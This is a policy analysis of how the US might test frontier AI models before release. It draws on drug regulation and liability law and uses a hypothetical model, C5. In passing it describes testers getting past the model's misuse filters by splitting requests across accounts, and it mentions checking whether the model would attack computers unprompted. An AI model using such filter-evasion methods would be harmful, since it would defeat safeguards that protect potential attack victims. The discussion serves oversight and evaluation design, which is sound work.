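Regulators often accept a surrogate end point, a quicker measurement that stands in for the result people care about. For example, they may accept evidence that a drug shrinks tumors in place of evidence that patients live longer. C5's practice break-ins are also a surrogate, because nobody can wait to count real attacks.

A surrogate can mislead even experienced regulators. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected them to prevent deaths after heart attacks. A large trial later found that the death rate was more than twice as high among patients on the drugs (63 of 755) as among those on a placebo (26 of 743).

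AI testers can agree on an end point in advance, as the FDA does, and the agency and Corvane did so with the 2% limit. But they don't yet have a body of evidence linking test scores to real harm. An agency could start collecting it by comparing models' test results with later incident reports. If models that score twice as high on practice break-ins aren't involved in more real attacks, the agency should look for a better test.

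The FDA assesses a drug's benefits as well as its harms. The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to show what their systems achieve, because without that evidence nobody can tell whether a risk is worth taking. The argument is strong for a program that claims to diagnose disease but weaker for catastrophic misuse. A patient accepts a drug's side effects in the hope of getting better, but most victims of an attack would have gained nothing from C5.

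#### Measurable harm

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often it occurs and how serious it is. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with AI, where experts may not be able to assign probabilities to the harms they can name, and where there may be harms nobody has imagined. They consider the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI to be enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

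AI is easier to measure than a drug in one respect. A drug trial with 3,000 patients is very expensive and can injure some of them, but testers can make 30,000 attacks on a copy of C5 without hurting anyone, provided the test system is isolated. They can therefore measure a filter's failure rate more precisely than the FDA can measure many side effects.

The comparison with drug regulation is harder to make for what happens after a bad approval. Drug injuries usually occur one patient at a time, so a bad approval produces warnings while most of the harm can still be avoided. A single attack with a biological weapon might kill thousands of people before anyone has a warning. Carpenter and Ezell also caution against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a world-ending disaster.

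Regulators learned much of what they know from failures, and they had time to learn. American drug law took most of a century to develop, and its major reforms followed disasters. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements, could teach regulators how to run stricter ones, but they acknowledge that the worst risks may not leave time for regulators to learn this way.

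#### Enforcement

The power to refuse a company's next product would work at least as well for AI as it does for drugs. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason to cooperate with the FDA. Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests in 2015 after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 diesel cars. An AI developer that launches four models a year would need the agency's approval even more often, whereas a fine would be a minor expense.

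The largest training runs are also easier to regulate because they use enough computing power to be noticeable. Carpenter and Ezell worry that cheaper training could make them harder to notice, and that companies could move to countries with weaker rules. But strict rules in one country don't always lead others to offer weaker ones. European drug regulation was less demanding than American regulation at first, then moved toward the American standard.

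#### The ability to recall

An online AI service has its clearest advantage in recalls. Corvane could switch off C5 for every customer within minutes. Carmakers have to write to owners, order parts and repair the cars one by one, and many owners never bring their cars in. But a company could not switch off other people's copies of an open-weight or stolen model.

A regulator also needs to find out when something goes wrong. Doctors report side effects to the FDA, and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they distrust. The AI Now Institute describes these groups as a second line of defense when the approval process is not rigorous enough. It finds little like them in AI. A hospital that is hacked may never learn which model the attacker used. Corvane might know from its logs, which is a good reason to require developers to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them.

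Even regulators that know of a danger may hesitate to use their powers. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, and officials could have investigated General Motors in 2007. Stopping a popular product causes immediate and visible disruption, while the next accident may never happen. An AI law could counter this hesitation by specifying in advance when the agency must respond. For example, if C5's filters fail more than 5% of the time in a test after release, the law could require the agency to suspend the affected features within three days or publish its reasons for leaving them on.

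## Dividing the work between the two layers

With drugs, aircraft and cars, the maker tests first, so a government check is worth its cost only if it catches dangerous products that the maker missed. How many it catches depends on how good the agency's tests are, and at least as much on how different they are from the maker's.

### What the second test catches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers release 40 frontier models and major updates a year, and 2 of them are dangerous. The developers' own processes miss 20% of dangerous products, so an average of 0.4 a year reach the agency undetected. The agency, working alone, would miss 30% of dangerous products.

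If the agency's mistakes are unrelated to the developers', it misses 30% of that 20%, so 6% of all dangerous products get past both. But if the agency mostly repeats the developers' tests, it might miss 80% of what they missed, and 16% of all dangerous products would get past both.

The agency also makes the opposite mistake. If it wrongly holds 10% of the 38 safe products, it delays 3.8 of them a year.

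| | No agency | Agency with unrelated mistakes | Agency that mostly repeats company tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products caught by the agency each year | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Dangerous products released each year | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Average time between dangerous releases | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Safe products held for each dangerous one caught | | 14 | 48 |
| Average harm at which the holds pay for themselves | | $2.7 billion | $9.5 billion |

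The last row assumes that each wrongful hold lasts a month and costs $200 million, the same as a month's delay for C5. The holds then cost $760 million a year. If a dangerous release does $1 billion of harm on average, neither agency is worth having. At $5 billion, only the agency that runs its own tests is worth having. At $50 billion, both are, because even the agency that repeats company tests prevents $4 billion of harm a year.

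The average has to include dangerous products that never cause a disaster. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is only $500 million, and neither agency pays for itself. At 10%, the expected harm is $5 billion. The case for federal testing therefore depends heavily on this probability, which nobody knows well.

Improving the first layer can also be a better use of money than adding a poor second one. If developers halved their miss rate to 10%, they would catch another 0.2 dangerous products a year, more than twice as many as an agency that mostly repeats their tests would catch.

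Repeating a company's tests usually gives the same results, even if the tests are flawed, so agreement is easily mistaken for confirmation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A second team that reran the validation on the same data would have got the same reassuring answer, as the EPA did with Volkswagen's diesels.

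The agency should therefore concentrate on what a single company can't do, such as testing models from every developer. If it finds that splitting a request gets past C5's filters, it can try the same method on four rival models the next day. Companies would find this harder to arrange among themselves because, as Ball points out, sharing such information directly could break antitrust law. The developer, however, is better placed to test half-trained copies of its model and to search its customer logs for attacks.

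An agency could also measure how much its mistakes overlap with a company's. Someone outside both teams could plant the same 20 weaknesses in two copies of an old model and give one to each team. If Corvane's red team misses 10 and the agency misses 8 of the same 10, the agency needs different tests or different people.

### Shavell's model of rules and lawsuits

Developers also have a reason to be careful if victims can sue them afterwards. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) worked out when safety rules and lawsuits do better together than either does alone. His model covers accidents in general.

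In the model, each company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident does harm *h*, which varies by company. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so companies that could do more harm should spend more.

**With lawsuits alone**, a company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm and spends too little on care.

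With a rule alone, the regulator has to set one standard for every company, because it knows the range of possible harms but not which of them each company could cause. The best single standard suits the average company, so it is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the riskiest.

When companies face both a safety rule and lawsuits, each spends the greater of what the rule requires and what lawsuits make worthwhile. Lawsuits lead the riskiest companies to spend more than the rule requires, so the regulator can lower the standard and stop overburdening the safest ones.

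Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, an earlier version of the article, gives a numerical example. The possible harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, in steps of $1,000. Without lawsuits, the best standard is $86.12 of care. With them, it depends on how much companies own and how often victims sue:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard | Companies the standard affects |
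|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the first two cases, rules and lawsuits together are better than either alone. In the third, lawsuits are too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so they add nothing to it.

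An AI catastrophe would be a more extreme version of the third case. Suppose C5 contributes to an attack that causes $50 billion in harm, Corvane can pay only $5 billion, and the victims have a 50% chance of being able to trace the attack to C5 and sue. Corvane then expects to pay $2.5 billion, or 5% of the harm, so the threat of lawsuits can't replace a strict federal limit on risks of this size.

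Smaller harms are closer to the first two cases. If a criminal uses C5 to cause $300 million in damage to a hospital chain, Corvane can afford to pay in full. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to fix weaknesses that the federal test doesn't cover.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. The more companies underestimate the risk, the stricter the standard should be. For example, intelligence agencies may know that a hostile government has started using American models to plan attacks. The agencies may be unable to tell Corvane, but the federal tester can tighten the limit.

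*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, knowledge of the risk mostly favors lawsuits because developers know their models best, and so does running cost because courts have work to do only after someone is hurt. The company's ability to pay and the likelihood that victims would sue favor regulation.

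Shavell's model is a guide to reasoning rather than a forecast. It assumes that the regulator knows how much each dollar spent on care improves safety, which no AI agency knows yet. It is also too pessimistic in assuming that the regulator can't tell companies apart. A federal tester examines each AI model and could set a stricter limit for a more capable one.

### Liability after a federal pass

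Suppose C5 passes its federal test in month 11 and a criminal uses it against the hospital chain a year later. Congress has to decide whether passing the test protects Corvane from a lawsuit.

Meeting a safety standard normally does not make an American company immune from lawsuits. Shavell regarded this as consistent with his model, in which lawsuits do the most good by pushing companies beyond the minimum. In the first case in the table, the riskiest company spends about $89 on care because it fears being sued. If meeting the $70 standard protected it from all lawsuits, his formula shows that it would spend only $70 and its chance of causing an accident would be more than six times as high.

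#### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law sometimes overrides the usual rule. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. It held that people can't sue a pesticide maker under state law for failing to warn of cancer if the EPA approved the label without such a warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The justices did not divide along the usual ideological lines, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

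The result came from a clause in the pesticide statute that bars states from imposing different labeling requirements. In 2008 the Court had read a similar clause to bar many lawsuits over medical devices that the FDA had approved. But in 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug with an FDA-approved label, because the drug statute had no such clause for prescription drugs. The right of Corvane's victims to sue could therefore depend on whether an AI law contains a similar clause.

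The dissent in *Durnell* warned that manufacturers may have less incentive to seek new warnings when they learn of new risks, according to a commentary from IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. This concern is stronger for AI because attackers keep finding new ways past C5's filters, while a pesticide's ingredients stay the same. If the pass barred lawsuits, Corvane would have less reason to repair a weakness before the agency noticed it.

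ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that compliance should not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Congress should put a similar rule in the statute even if nobody is asking for protection from liability, because a loosely worded ban on state "requirements" that differ from federal ones could create that protection by accident.

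#### Rewarding a developer that discloses its weaknesses

The case for giving developers some protection from liability is that a careful developer can still cause harm, and a jury that knows how an attack happened may think it was easy to foresee. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes reduced liability for developers that document their safety work thoroughly. It also accepts that regulation is needed alongside lawsuits, which come too late to prevent every harm.

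Legal protection could encourage developers to be honest if it covered only the risks they disclosed. Corvane's safety case assumed that each attacker had one account. If Corvane had disclosed this weakness to the agency, a court could spare it punitive damages (extra payments meant to punish) but still make it compensate the hospitals. Corvane would lose this protection if it had hidden the weakness, changed C5 without telling the agency, or learned of a new attack and done nothing for a week. Either way, a jury could hear about the federal pass as evidence that Corvane took care.

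#### Making sure the developer can pay

Congress could also raise the amount that a developer can pay. American nuclear plants each carry $500 million of liability insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each company a reason to care about the others' safety.

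Insurers can encourage care by charging riskier companies more, but only if they can tell which companies are riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) considers other reasons why a frontier developer might take too little care, including managers' focus on short-term profits and the possibility that the industry is too big to fail. Insurance would do little to make a company more careful if it expects the government to rescue it.

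Several lawmakers want to combine rules with liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI companies alongside a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on liability depends partly on whether it blocks state lawsuits. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

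### Objections to a second layer

#### Speed and delay

Wrongful holds are the smaller part of the delay. If all 40 releases waited a month for their tests, the cost would be $8 billion a year at C5's rate, more than ten times the cost of the holds. Some delays also lead to deaths. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

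Federal testers could avoid most of the waiting by starting while the developer is still finishing its own work. The agency could also reduce wrongful holds by holding only products that fail two separate tests. If mistakes in the two tests are unrelated, wrongful holds fall from 3.8 a year to 0.38, while the number of dangerous products caught falls from 0.28 to about 0.2. Requiring two failures is worthwhile unless the average dangerous release does more than about $8 billion of harm. The agency could therefore require two failures for ordinary risks and one for the gravest.

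#### Developers who relax

A developer may do less testing if it expects the agency to find any problems. In the invented example, developers miss 20% of dangerous products. If the agency runs its own tests and catches 70% of what developers miss, the country would be worse off than with no agency only if developers began missing more than two thirds of dangerous products. If the agency mostly repeats the developers' tests, a rise to just over 25% would be enough.

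The agency can make carelessness expensive. C5's failure cost Corvane three months of sales, or $600 million, which would pay for much more red-teaming. But a developer that fears failure may prepare only for the tests it expects, so the agency has to keep changing some of them. It would also help if the agency published how often each company's products fail on the first attempt, because customers could see which developers were relying on the agency to find their mistakes.

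#### False assurance

People may treat a federal pass as proof that a product is safe. After the developers' own checks, about 1 in 96 products in the example is still dangerous. A federal pass lowers this to about 1 in 320 if the agency has its own tests, but only to about 1 in 120 if it mostly repeats the company's. The certificate would look the same in both cases, and a hospital might cite it as a reason to delay updating its own security.

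A detailed result would mislead fewer people than a certificate. For C5, the agency could report that in month 11 testers got past the filters in 11 of 1,000 attempts, and that they did not test whether C5 would attack computers without its user asking. The agency could also give the report an expiry date. Insurers and security companies would read the report closely, though few customers would.

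#### Capture by industry

Companies with a lot at stake will try to influence whoever regulates them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that aimed to discourage AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

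By mid-October the fund was struggling. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and groups that favor AI safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. This suggests that the industry can't simply buy the result it wants. But the meetings where officials choose a test method get far less attention than elections and cost less to influence.

If industry captured the agency completely and the agency passed every product, there would be 0.4 dangerous releases a year, the same number as with no agency. The country would be worse off mainly if the agency's approval also blocked lawsuits or replaced stricter state laws. Keeping those lawsuits and state laws in place therefore limits the damage if the agency fails.

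#### Political misuse

If the government can hold products, a president could use that power against companies he dislikes. Refusing to pass an AI statute does not remove this danger, because the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without one. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that a new law would achieve little if officials could still impose a "kill switch" through export controls. They want Congress to require export-control orders to meet the same standards as the rest of the system.

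Anthropic's draft bill would rely on the courts instead. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. A judge should weigh the harm from leaving the model on sale too, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to do so.

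#### Advantage to large companies

Testing rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If the staff, audits and documents cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.2% of its revenue on them, and one with $100 million spends 20%. Large developers might welcome rules that keep new competitors out.

Exempting small developers helps at first, but Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability that is expensive today costs roughly a tenth as much within about a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $10 million in two years, which many exempt companies could afford.

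The agency could reduce the burden by running a standard set of tests free for any developer below a certain size, funded by the levy on large developers. Small developers would still have to build adequate safeguards. That cost is harder to remove, and a company whose model can break into hospital computer systems should bear at least some of it.

#### Competition with China

Critics worry that testing would let Chinese developers catch up. The British AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack capability, so a one-month testing delay matters. But the loss would not grow with each release. If an American company is six months ahead and every launch waits a month, its public lead drops to five months and stays there, because the company keeps training new models while the agency tests the finished one.

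The delay could slow research if lost sales left a company with less money for computing. A federal test could also protect the lead by finding a weakness that would let a foreign government steal a model's weights.

A stronger version of the objection is that the two-phase approach does nothing about Chinese open-weight models, which Americans can download as soon as they are released. Federal testers can examine those models afterwards and warn people about them, but they can't order the developers to fix them. Strict US rules could also push some customers toward these untested models.

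### Positions on how to divide the work

#### Mostly private governance

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the United States should for now rely "just as much, if not more" on private governance as on government rules. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly, and governments are bad at pursuing goals they can't define. He adds that governments are slow partly by design, because they can imprison people and seize their property, so their rules should be predictable and hard to change. Private bodies don't have these powers, so they can experiment more freely.

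He compares much of AI policy to a debate about environmental permits on a spacecraft carrying the first colonists to Mars. One reader replied that permits would quickly become a priority if someone on board planned to poison the water. The reader found the essay's weak point, which is that it treats rules against mass casualties much like any other rules.

Ball admits that relying on private governance means trusting the AI industry with a lot of power, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies. In his 2025 paper on private certification, he also says that developers should, as one safeguard, give models to the government for national security tests before release. He is therefore closer to the two-phase approach than his general argument suggests, at least for the most serious risks.

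#### Binding government standards

In the September letter, ARI (2026) and 19 other groups, from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, called for enforceable government standards. They also want independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and want states to remain free to go further.

ARI doesn't trust companies to set their own limits. In its separate list of minimum conditions, it claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI wants the government to do the checking first, because there is no independent private market for it yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over if a healthy market develops, but the government would keep the power to step in.

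This order makes sense because the agency would learn what a good test looks like before judging someone else's. But testing would start slowly if the agency had few skilled staff, and officials might be reluctant to give up the work later. A law could address that reluctance by requiring the agency to compare its results with those of private testers every two years and publish the comparison.

#### Required audits and licenses

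In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Beier and MacCarthy propose a license for every frontier model. A technical agency such as NIST would set the standards with help from industry, academics and civil society groups. The standards would at first cover only cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Approved private auditors would check each model, and a government body would issue the license. If that body did not act on an audit within a set time, the law would treat the audit as approved.

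The deadline protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, but it also makes the auditor's judgment more important, because a lenient audit serves as a license if nobody reviews it in time. As with IVOs, the proposal would be safer if the government chose the auditor or reran some of the tests. For C5, a company-paid auditor that never tried splitting requests would have reported a 1% failure rate, and an overworked agency might have let the deadline pass.

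They would leave state lawsuits in place, which fits Shavell's model. A developer could still have to pay for harm that the auditor and the agency both failed to foresee.

#### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues favor several kinds of defense against AI risks, and they call resilience the most neglected. Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, whichever model is involved. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models or restricting access to them can be enough. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

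The earlier risk calculation multiplied 200 attackers by a 2% chance of getting past C5's filters and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a success ends in catastrophe. Corvane can halve the total by cutting the filter failure rate to 1%, but this doesn't reduce the risk from other models. If better security at hospitals and power companies cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 2,000, the total also halves, and the improvement applies to attacks using open-weight, foreign and stolen models as well.

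Resilience also has limits. Thousands of organizations would have to replace old equipment, and many lack the money and staff. Some defenses, such as vaccine stockpiles, work only against anticipated dangers. Early tests of new models could show which defenses are most urgent. If Ball's estimate of falling costs is right, a federal test of C5 would give hospitals roughly a year's warning before much smaller developers could build a similar model. Neither Corvane nor the federal testers can repair the hospitals' computers, so Congress would have to pay for some of that work separately.
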